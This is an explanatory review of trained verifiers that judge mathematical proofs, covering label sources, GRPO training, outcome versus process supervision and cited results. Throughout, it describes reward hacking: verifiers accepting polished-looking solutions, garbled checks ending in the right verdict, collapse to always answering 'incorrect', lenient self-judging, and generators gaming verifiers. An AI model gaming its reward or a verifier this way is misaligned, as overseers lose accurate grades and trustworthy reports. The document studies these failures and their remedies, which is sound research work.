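# Reward hacking and shortcut learning in trained verifiers that judge mathematical solutions

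## What is a trained verifier, and how does it learn from right-or-wrong labels?

A verifier is a language model trained to judge whether a mathematical solution or proof is correct. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator. Researchers build verifiers because a simple program can compare a final number with an answer key but cannot judge whether an argument in ordinary prose is valid, and a proof has no final number to compare. Most verifiers learn from binary labels, which mark each training solution as correct or incorrect without giving a reason. Because these labels don't specify how to reach a judgment, a verifier can do well in training without checking much of the solution, and a generator can learn to write whatever such a verifier accepts.

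Take the equation (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 and this solution:

1. The product of x + 3 and 2 − x is 4.
2. So x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4.
3. So x = 1 or x = −2.

Both values are correct and are the equation's only solutions, but Step 2 is invalid. When a product is 0, one of its factors must be 0, but when a product is 4, neither factor has to be 4. If the right-hand side were 6, the same method would give x = 3 or x = −4, and neither would solve the equation.

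An answer matcher compares "1 or −2" with the reference answer and passes the solution. Some matchers use string and algebra rules, and others are language models fine-tuned to recognise equivalent answers, including several compared in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based matchers often reject right answers, while model-based ones do better on fixed test sets but are easier for a generator to fool during training. Many papers call both kinds "verifiers", although neither reads the reasoning. Whether it was a mistake to pass the solution depends on what the designer wanted to reward. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

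A whole-solution verifier takes the problem and all three steps and returns one verdict, or a probability that the solution is correct. A good one rejects this solution. A process reward model scores each step, so it should pass step 1 and fail step 2. Whether step 3 also fails depends on the convention. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, mark every step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect, whereas Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, supervised steps only up to and including the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get one score for a solution, so scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90 would give about 0.09. Either kind of verifier can also write a critique, which explains what is wrong or right, before giving its verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, trains one model to answer yes or no,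 another to list step verdicts, and another to write a rationale before each step verdict.

### Two ways of training

The older method fits a scoring model, which outputs a number and no text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual loss, binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [ zᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here zᵢ is the label of solution i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rᵢ is the model's estimated probability that the solution is correct. For any given solution, only one of the two terms is nonzero. Suppose the model gives the solution above a score of 0.9. If the label came from the final answer, it is 1, and the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If an expert read the steps and labeled the solution 0, the loss is −log 0.1, about 2.30, and training pushes the score down hard. Step 2 does not appear in the formula, so it can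 influence the model only through the label.

The newer method starts from a model that writes out its check of a solution and then gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards responses whose verdict matches the label, which makes similar responses more likely. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases the correctness reward only on the final verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three grades (0, 0.5 and 1) instead of two. In its basic recipe, a response that follows the required format earns a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted grade and the expert's grade.

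*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding right verdicts should also improve how a verifier assesses the steps, because responses that assess the steps accurately will more often end in the right verdict. The argument holds only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the model needs its written reasoning to predict that outcome. A verifier that can guess the label from an easier cue does not meet the second condition.

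A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses, assigns each a reward rᵢ, and computes an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

It then makes every token (word or word fragment) of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits the size of each update, and most versions add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used eight per proof to train a verifier that labels steps.

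Suppose the solution above is labeled "incorrect" and six of eight responses reach that verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only one response in eight is right, that response gets +2.65. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every response fails or nearly every one succeeds, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Some later variants drop the division. Every sentence in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is insightful or empty.

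### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label solutions is to check their final answers, and modern verifiers began with this method. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 grade-school problems and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to generate solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier to predict the labels. They used squared error as the loss and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem, ranked them with the verifier and returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

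The models that Cobbe and colleagues used are several generations old, and current models find the problems easy, but their verifier design is still in use and some of the doubts they raised remain. They knew that their labeling method counted some solutions with flawed reasoning as correct. They also found that a verifier much smaller than its generator still worked well, and took this as a sign that it "may often be relying on relatively coarse heuristics". When the small verifier chose among more solutions, results improved up to about 400 solutions and then got worse. They thought this happened because a wide enough search turns up solutions that fool the verifier.

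Human experts can label the reasoning itself, but this takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems with short answers. On recent olympiad problems, Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps, or over 15 minutes per step, including reviews.

A compromise is to use labels on which models agree. Yang and colleagues collected five judgments of each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then audited samples from each batch of proofs that shared a problem source, prompting method and generator. They discarded 12 of the 30 batches, and in the rest the models' labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. Shao and colleagues began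 with expert grades and, for their last two rounds of training, replaced them entirely with labels from repeated automatic checks.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean's language, and Lean's result on the formal version becomes the label for the prose version. This yielded 152,000 step labels without human annotation. Although Lean's checks are exact, the labels can be wrong because a formal step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. Another model audited 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest error classes and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound.

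### What people use a verifier for

Cobbe and colleagues' procedure, now called best-of-N selection, is to sample N solutions, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues used it to compare kinds of supervision. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, a process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a whole-solution model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a plain majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of step labels, though step labels also did better in a smaller controlled experiment. Best-of-N selection tolerates some scoring errors because the verifier only has to rank a correct solution first, so scores that are uniformly too high or too low do no harm.

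A verifier can also supply the reward for training a generator. The generator, called the policy during reinforcement learning, writes several proofs, the verifier scores them, and GRPO shifts the policy towards those that scored well. Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator this way. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses the same method to train a small proof-writing model, with a general-purpose language model as the judge. During this training, the solutions that the verifier judges keep changing in response to its scores.

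The remaining use is grading a benchmark, where each verdict has to be right on its own, not just relative to others. Shao and colleagues graded solutions to 91 in-house problems by a majority vote over eight analyses from their final verifier. That verifier was trained in the same loop as the generator, so a kind of error it misses could inflate both the reward and the grade. Their competition results are more reliable because mathematicians assessed those proofs: five of the six problems solved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

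### Counting a verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier judges 200 solutions, of which 150 are valid.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Invalid solutions | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that the verifier accepts, here 144/150 or 96%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects, here 15/50 or 30%. The 35 invalid solutions it accepted are false acceptances, and the 6 valid solutions it rejected are false rejections. Overall accuracy is 79.5%, only 4.5 percentage points above the 75% that the verifier would score by accepting every solution.

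Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, removes that illusion:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is about 46% for the table and 0 for a verifier that accepts everything. Pandit and colleagues report it beside balanced accuracy, the simple average of the two rates. On single steps, the open model Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% and a Balanced F1 of 18.4%, which means one rate was about 98% and the other about 10%. The low one is presumably the TNR, since Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct. The two rates are closer together in stronger models. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting had a Balanced F1 of 76.0% on model-written proofs. Its TPR was 78.9% and its TNR was 73.3%, so it still accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

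### Shortcuts, reward hacking and who is gaming whom

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. A verifier can fail the same way. If the correct solutions in its training data mostly reach a tidy conclusion and the incorrect ones tend to break off, then apparent completeness predicts the label, and the verifier can learn the shortcut of accepting whatever looks finished. Completeness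 is then a surface cue, a feature of the text that correlates with correctness but doesn't make a solution correct.

Reward hacking is a related idea from reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a household robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, although its owner cares equally about the attic and two other rooms. The robot earns more reward by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply the idea to language models, where the imperfect reward may be a human preference score, an answer matcher or another model's verdict. The term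 is often used more loosely to mean earning a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, even if true performance stays the same.

With verifiers, this can happen in two places. The first is the verifier's own training, where the reward is meant to measure checking but is given for agreeing with the label. If the solution above is labeled "incorrect", a response that objects to step 1, which is sound, and then concludes "incorrect" earns as much as one that finds the error in step 2. This is reward hacking by the verifier, and it can happen even when no generator is being trained.

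When a generator is trained against a verifier, its reward is the verifier's verdict, which is meant to measure whether the mathematics is valid. If the verifier accepts whatever looks finished, the generator can earn more reward by learning to produce solutions that look finished. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The generator can game the verifier this way even if the verifier never gamed its own reward, because an ordinary error works just as well if the generator can trigger it often enough. The symptoms also differ. A verifier that games its reward gives right verdicts for wrong reasons, or fails when the cue it relies on no longer matches correctness. When a generator games its verifier, the reward keeps rising but grades from independent experts do not.

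## Why can a verifier earn good marks without checking the reasoning?

A binary label specifies the verdict a verifier should give but not how to reach it. Two rules that give the same verdicts on the training solutions earn the same marks, even if one checks the argument line by line and the other only looks at how tidy the page is. The labels underdetermine the rule because they fit several and don't identify the one the designer wanted.

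Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules separate the training pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network sorted by position. People would sort by shape, but nothing in the pictures or the labels marks shape as the intended rule.

A network learns whichever rule is easiest for it, given its architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that gradient descent favors simple functions. A language model needs little beyond its existing fluency to tell whether a solution looks finished, but to check a proof it must test every inference. If judging by appearance scores nearly as well, training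 puts little pressure on the model to learn to check the reasoning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO can stall at the same point, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all agree, even if they all judged by appearance and reached the wrong verdict.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. A training set holds 1,000 accurately labeled solutions, half of them valid, and some of them look polished.

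| | Polished | Unpolished |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions | 450 | 50 |
| Invalid solutions | 100 | 400 |

On 1,000 solutions, half of them valid, a verifier that accepts whatever looks polished gets 450 + 400 = 850 verdicts right, or 85%. A verifier that checks the steps, catches 80% of the invalid solutions and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones gets 400 + 475 = 875 right, or 87.5%. Checking the steps therefore adds only 25 correct verdicts per 1,000.

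Now suppose a better writer produces the invalid solutions, so that 450 of the 500 look polished. Judging by polish gets 450 + 50 = 500 of the 1,000 solutions right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its TPR is still 90%, but its TNR drops from 80% to 10%. The checker stays at 87.5%, as long as polish doesn't make errors harder to find.

A real verifier can also combine the two rules. Suppose it accepts a solution only if it looks polished and the check finds no error, and the check's mistakes are unrelated to polish. It then scores about 91% on the original set, better than either rule alone, and about 84% after the change, worse than checking alone. So a verifier that has learned to check still raises its training score by also using polish, which makes up for some of the check's mistakes. That gain disappears if the check is nearly perfect, or if polish is equally common among valid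 and invalid solutions.

### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

The example assumed accurate labels, but labels based on final answers also pass invalid solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose 100 of the 500 invalid solutions do so, and half of those look polished. Judging by polish still matches 850 labels, but the realistic checker now matches only 815 because it is marked wrong on 80 solutions whose errors it found. Even a perfect checker would match only 900. Since judging by polish scores higher than the realistic checker, training favors polish over checking. This reversal depends on the invalid solutions with right answers being polished more often than other invalid ones. If 20 of the 100 were polished, the same share as among all invalid solutions, the checker would keep its small lead.

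How often a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning depends heavily on the problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had raters check solutions to grade-school problems whose final answers were right. The raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from a model trained to imitate worked solutions and 19.8% of those from a model trained on final answers alone. They disagreed a lot, so both figures are rough.

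Studies from 2025 found much higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers on olympiad problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with final-answer rewards. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning over three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions, or 49.6%, had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of the 13 solutions with right answers had sound reasoning.

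Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, got an even worse result with 455 problems from the IMO shortlists, five models and seven expert evaluators. On the problems with a definite answer, the models got between 31% and 63% right. Among the solutions with right answers, 14.3% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini and 12.5% of those from o1 were fully correct, as were none from the other three models. These percentages probably come from small counts, since 14.3% is one in seven and 12.5% is one in eight. One example problem asks for all functions with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it works, and gives it as the answer without ruling out any other function. An answer matcher would pass this solution even though it leaves out most of what the problem requires.

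*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports a far lower rate of right answers with wrong solutions, 21 cases or 5%, in a test with 50 problems. But the 5% is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers. Among right answers alone, the solution was wrong in 3 of 17 for GPT-4o and 2 of 32 for o1-preview.

Some of the spread comes from problem difficulty. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked solutions by hand on three benchmarks and found that a larger share of one model's right answers came from flawed solutions on harder benchmarks. Using a reward model to pick the best of many samples raised accuracy, but the answers were still right more often than the whole solutions were. The studies also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues allowed minor slips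 that didn't affect the answer, while Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the ones before.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies 131 flaws in the reasoning of a small model trained on final answers. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 21 cases, the right result simply appeared after confused working, which the paper calls a "miracle step". To test whether the model was recalling these answers, the researchers made it answer without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flaw. This is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it.

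The same paper tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen this way, these rates don't carry over to ordinary problems. The models are also all more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better on the same questions. But if the link with difficulty holds, right answers with flawed reasoning will still turn up on problems near the limit of a generator's ability, where people most want a verifier.

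### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

A verifier trained on final-answer labels can also earn good marks by ignoring the steps, solving the problem itself and comparing answers. In the invented example, a verifier that always solved the problem correctly would match all 1,000 labels, 100 more than a perfect checker of the steps. This strategy is sound for numerical answers and, unlike most shortcuts, works on new problems. But like an answer matcher, it would pass the previous section's flawed solution to (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4.

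An easier shortcut is to memorize the answers. The verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained saw many solutions to each problem, so they could learn its answer and look for it. The researchers found that verifiers didn't help when the training set was small, and thought this was because a verifier overfits to the right answers faster than it learns general properties of good reasoning. A verifier that predicted correctness after every token eventually did better than one that gave a single prediction at the end. The researchers guessed that predicting after every token pushed it to judge the reasoning throughout.

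Shi and Jin (2025) trained Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its reasoning, using final-answer labels and a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. It was prompted to judge only whether the final answer was correct. In its written checks, it followed the steps of a solution and also substituted conclusions back into the conditions of the problem. Substitution can confirm an answer without showing whether the reasoning that led to it was sound.

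Some indirect evidence suggests that language models judge solutions by comparing the answers with their own, even without training as verifiers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 21 models judged one another's solutions on nine benchmarks, with labels that depended on the final answer. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to be better judges, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A judge that solves the problem and compares answers would behave this way, since it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. But a judge that reads every step could also miss the kinds of errors that it and models in its family tend to make.

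A verifier can't judge a proof of a given statement by comparing final answers. For example, a valid proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n ends with the same conclusion as a bad one that checks only n = 1, 2 and 3 and generalizes from them. If the verifier proves the statement itself, it only confirms that the statement is true, which was already known. Comparing its proof with the submitted one isn't enough either, because a valid proof can take a different route, as Mahdavi and colleagues point out in objecting to grading with reference solutions. High accuracy on numerical problems is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can judge proofs.

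### Outcome and process supervision

One response is to label the steps. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which trains on results. Step labels are also binary, but each covers a small piece of the argument, so fewer of the rules a verifier could learn fit all of them.

Outcome supervision did surprisingly well in its first thorough comparison with step-level supervision. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final answers, then started a second from its parameters and trained it on human step labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school math problems. When choosing among 96 samples per problem, the outcome-trained model picked a wrong final answer 14.8% of the time and the step-trained model 14.1%. More surprisingly, the outcome-trained model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels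 only 77% of the time.

Part of that difference could be an artifact of outcome labels, which mark every step of a failed solution as incorrect, including sound early ones. No model can predict at step 1 that step 5 will go wrong. But Uesato and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the final step. They suspected that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

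Better evidence comes from the solutions that the model selected. Among those with right answers, selection by the outcome-trained model cut the share with a faulty step from 11.4% to 4.4%. A verifier that looked only at answers could not have done this, since all these answers were right. A verifier that relied on some cue that goes with careful working could have, so the result rules out answer comparison more firmly than it rules out shortcuts. Uesato and colleagues also warned that their finding might depend on the kind of problem, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in grade-school mathematics. The 2025 measurements show that they often do on olympiad problems.

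Lightman and colleagues then found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder competition problems. In their most controlled experiment, they gave the same solutions three kinds of label: a mark for each step, one verdict on the whole reasoning, and a check of the final answer. A large model trained on step labels supplied the first two kinds in place of human labelers. The researchers trained small reward models on each set of labels and had them choose among 500 solutions per problem. Step labels worked best at every size of training set, and verdicts on the reasoning worked noticeably better than final-answer checks.

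The design separates two weaknesses of final-answer labels. Verdicts on the reasoning work better than final-answer checks because they don't reward lucky solutions, and step labels work better still because they also locate the error. With only a verdict, the reward model has to infer where a solution went wrong. On hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, another "incorrect" label adds little information. Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of data explained the conflict with the earlier result, since in their experiments a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

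A verifier trained on step labels can still miss many solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* tested three detectors on such solutions, scoring them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An existing process reward model, trained on step labels, scored about 0.38. A small general-purpose model that received a list of the typical flaws and gave a yes-or-no verdict scored about 0.55, and a model trained to grade against a rubric written for each problem scored 0.69. The detectors differed in size, training and the information they received, so the gaps between their scores can't be attributed to the type of supervision alone.

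### When checking is the easiest rule

Underdetermination makes shortcuts possible but not inevitable. Every surface cue has exceptions, and a varied enough training set may contain so many that checking the reasoning is simpler than following a rule built from cues. Verifiers also no longer start from scratch. A model that can already reason through a proof has less to learn before it can check one, so checking may no longer be so hard to learn.

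Pandit and colleagues found some support for this on recent olympiad problems. They asked three leading models to judge the steps of their own solutions, and each model agreed with human experts on a larger share of steps than it had gotten right. A model that accepted every step would agree with the experts only on the correct ones, so these models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. The test used general-purpose models, though, so it supports the idea that models can check reasoning, but not that binary labels teach them to.

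*Heimdall* comes closer to a direct test. Its training data contained no proofs, yet Shi and Jin report that it detected most issues in difficult proofs when human experts evaluated it. If it had learned only to compare answers, it should have failed. However, it started from a reasoning model, so it may have had some of this ability before the training.

The training data also included problems so easy that every sampled solution was right, and others so hard that every one was wrong. Shi and Jin argue that such problems teach a verifier to judge the difficulty of the problem instead of looking for errors. They kept only problems with both right and wrong solutions, and the verifier became more accurate than one trained on everything. Similarly, when Lightman and colleagues chose solutions to label, they favored wrong ones that an existing reward model rated highly. They estimated that this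 made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones. In the invented example, this would mean adding more invalid solutions that look polished.

More data of the same kind would not have this effect. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset merely grows, because the larger dataset usually has the same biases. Ten thousand solutions with the proportions in the table would reward polish as much as one thousand. New data has to break the link between the cue and the label. Researchers can do that deliberately only for cues they know about, or for solutions that already fool a verifier they have. As proofs get harder, checking becomes less reliable while polish stays just as easy to detect, so a verifier gains more from relying on polish on the problems where checking is most needed.

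## What goes wrong when a verifier that writes out its checks is rewarded only for its verdict?

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can examine each step before it decides. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, nothing in the training maintains the quality of the written check. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained ProofVerifier, whose checks can run to thousands of tokens before ending in "True" or "False".

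A verifier that guesses at random earns the reward half the time, so a check full of nonsense can still end in the right verdict. GRPO then reinforces the nonsense along with the verdict, just as it would reinforce an invented objection. A generator gains far less from guessing. Answers on the AIME, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and a response with the right answer usually contains some relevant work.

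In some runs, accuracy fell suddenly while response lengths changed sharply. Yang and colleagues traced this to how the training program weighted responses of different lengths, and to malformed text that happened to end in the right verdict.

### Short acceptances and long diagnoses

Verifiers tend to write more when they reject a proof than when they accept one, because they can explain what is wrong and how to fix it. The weight that training gives to long and short responses can therefore also affect the verdicts.

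Suppose a group contains G responses and response i has |oᵢ| tokens. There are two standard ways to weight each token in response i, and Yang and colleagues mixed them:

- GRPO-style: wᵢ = 1 / (G · |oᵢ|)
- DAPO-style: wᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ |oⱼ|
- Balanced: wᵢ = η / (G · |oᵢ|) + (1 − η) / Σⱼ |oⱼ|

The first gives every response the same total weight, however long it is. The second, which takes its name from the open-source training system DAPO, gives every token the same weight. In the third, η sets the proportions of the mixture, and Yang and colleagues used 0.6. For a group of two, with a 200-token acceptance and a 2,000-token diagnosis, the weights are:

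| | Total weight of the acceptance | Total weight of the diagnosis | Weight per token, acceptance to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-style | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 to 1 |
| DAPO-style | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 to 1 |
| Balanced, η = 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | about 5 to 1 |

Under GRPO-style weighting, each token of the acceptance counts ten times as much as a token of the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues found that this amplified short acceptances early in training. Under DAPO-style weighting, the diagnosis supplies nine-tenths of the update, and responses grew long and repetitive. They also expected GRPO-style weighting to bias the verifier towards accepting proofs and DAPO-style weighting to bias it towards rejecting them.

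The weights alone don't explain the direction of the drift, because they scale penalties as well as rewards. A wrong acceptance is also discouraged ten times as strongly per token. Short acceptances become more common only if they are right more often than wrong, which was likely here because about two-thirds of the proofs in the training set were valid.

To compare the schemes, Yang and colleagues trained a verifier with each and plotted response length and reward. With GRPO-style weighting, the reward kept rising while the checks shrank until they contained little or no reasoning, so the problem wasn't visible from the reward alone. With DAPO-style weighting, the reward and the response length grew together. The mixture stayed between these extremes. The comparison supports the claim that the mixture makes training steadier, but it doesn't cover accuracy on test proofs, so it can't establish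 how much better the resulting verifier is.

### Malformed text that ends in the right verdict

Yang and colleagues show one check that deteriorated in this way. The verifier switches between describing the required output as "True" and as "True or False". It writes several times that it will now look for errors, and calls the proof "messy". It then cites "incorrect derivation of k, invalid assumptions, and computational mistakes" without demonstrating any of them, and ends with "False". The response was rewarded because the proof was invalid.

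The effect of such a response depends on the rest of its group. If it is the only one with the right verdict, its advantage is large, and every repeated phrase in it becomes more likely. Later responses then contain more repetition, and because some of them also end in the right verdict, the repetition spreads further. Severe degradation often followed 5 to 10 steps after the first signs. The model's choice of tokens became much more random. The reward fell almost to zero, well below the roughly half that guessing would have earned, because the model had stopped reaching a verdict at all.

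The remedy was a fluency judge, a second language model that reads each check and looks for repetition and incoherence. If it flags a check, the reward becomes zero even when the verdict is right. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning mode off, and showed it only the check, not the problem or the proof, so that the mathematics would not affect its judgment. If all eight responses in a group reached the right verdict but one was garbled, every advantage would be zero without the judge, and the garbled response would go unpunished. The judge's penalty lowers that response's advantage to −2.65.

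In one stretch of training, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses, or about 3 to 10 in a batch of 480. When people inspected its decisions, they found true positive and true negative rates of about 96%. That true negative rate can't hold for all the responses, because a judge that wrongly flagged 4% of the normal ones would have flagged more than 2% in total. The inspectors may have looked at a sample with a larger share of malformed text, so the rates are only a rough guide to how much the judge misses.

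The researchers also used the judge to decide when to stop a run. If it flagged odd responses for five steps in a row, they went back to the nearest saved version of the model. With the balanced weights and the judge, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps and 112 million generated tokens. Because that run used both changes, we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

A fluency judge doesn't see the proof or check the mathematics, so false claims still pass if they are written fluently. In one example that Yang and colleagues present as a success, the trained verifier rightly rejects a flawed proof about a board game, but one of its complaints is wrong. It says the word "trap" is undefined, although the proof defines it.

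### Collapse to a single verdict

A verifier can also write fluent checks but give every solution the same verdict. Suppose 80% of the training solutions are wrong. A verifier that always answers "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.8. A verifier that checks the reasoning, with a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 80%, earns 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78. The first verifier scores slightly higher, although its Balanced F1 is 0 and the second's is about 75%. If half the solutions were right, the first would earn 0.5 and the second 0.75.

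GRPO can train a verifier to give the same verdict on every solution before it learns to check them. While the verifier can't yet tell right solutions from wrong ones, each wrong solution pushes it towards "incorrect", and each right solution pushes it about equally hard towards "correct". If there are four wrong solutions for every right one, the net push is towards "incorrect". As the verifier gets closer to always answering "incorrect", it answers "correct" less and less often, and soon there are almost no "correct" verdicts to reward.

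Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different team from ProofVerifier's, observed this collapse in *Critique to Verify*. Their reward was similar to ProofVerifier's, with a program extracting the final "True" or "False" and comparing it with the label. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the verifier soon answered "False" to nearly everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem, and the reward and the F1 score then both rose gradually.

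*RL Tango* (2025) reports the same collapse in a system that trains a generator and a verifier in turns. The verifier had to judge every step as well as the whole solution, and its format score dropped if it left out the justification for a step. But its correctness reward depended only on the final verdict, and most of the generator's early solutions were wrong. With standard GRPO, the verifier quickly began answering "incorrect" every time, which the paper calls a "trivial but locally stable solution". A format score doesn't prevent this, because the verifier can justify every step judgment in the required form and still end every response with "incorrect".

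When the solutions come from a generator that is still learning, the mix of right and wrong ones keeps changing. *RL Tango* therefore adjusts the weights instead of the data. It multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on whether the solution was right or wrong:

s₊ ∝ 1/√n₊ for right solutions, s₋ ∝ 1/√n₋ for wrong ones

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the program smooths the factors over successive batches. With 20 right and 80 wrong solutions, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one, which reduces the bias towards "incorrect" from 4:1 to 2:1. This partial correction may be enough, because the imbalance is worst early in training and shrinks as the generator improves.

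*LaSeR* (2025) found that a similar correction also helps when a model scores its own solutions. Reweighting the two classes reduced the model's bias towards the more common one, and its accuracy at solving problems stayed high.

In one of ProofVerifier's ablations, Yang and colleagues trained only on rephrased proofs, and accuracy fell from the starting model's 71.6% to 69.9%. They attributed the drop to a lack of variety. But nearly nine in ten of the rephrased training proofs were valid, and this imbalance may also have led the verifier to accept proofs too readily.

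Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions removes the reward for always giving the same verdict. It doesn't remove the reward for other shortcuts, such as guessing from the difficulty of the problem, which Shi and Jin tried to prevent.

Collapse towards acceptance has a different cause when one model both writes the responses and judges them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studied this in a model trained to follow instructions, not to solve mathematical problems. If the model's own verdict is the reward, the model can raise it by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and the training objective doesn't distinguish the two. The same parameters do both jobs, and the judge tends to miss the errors that the writer misses. Without measures to stabilize training, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Balancing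 right and wrong examples would not remove the incentive to judge leniently, because that incentive doesn't come from skewed labels. A separate verifier with fixed parameters would at least stop the model from raising its reward by changing the judge.

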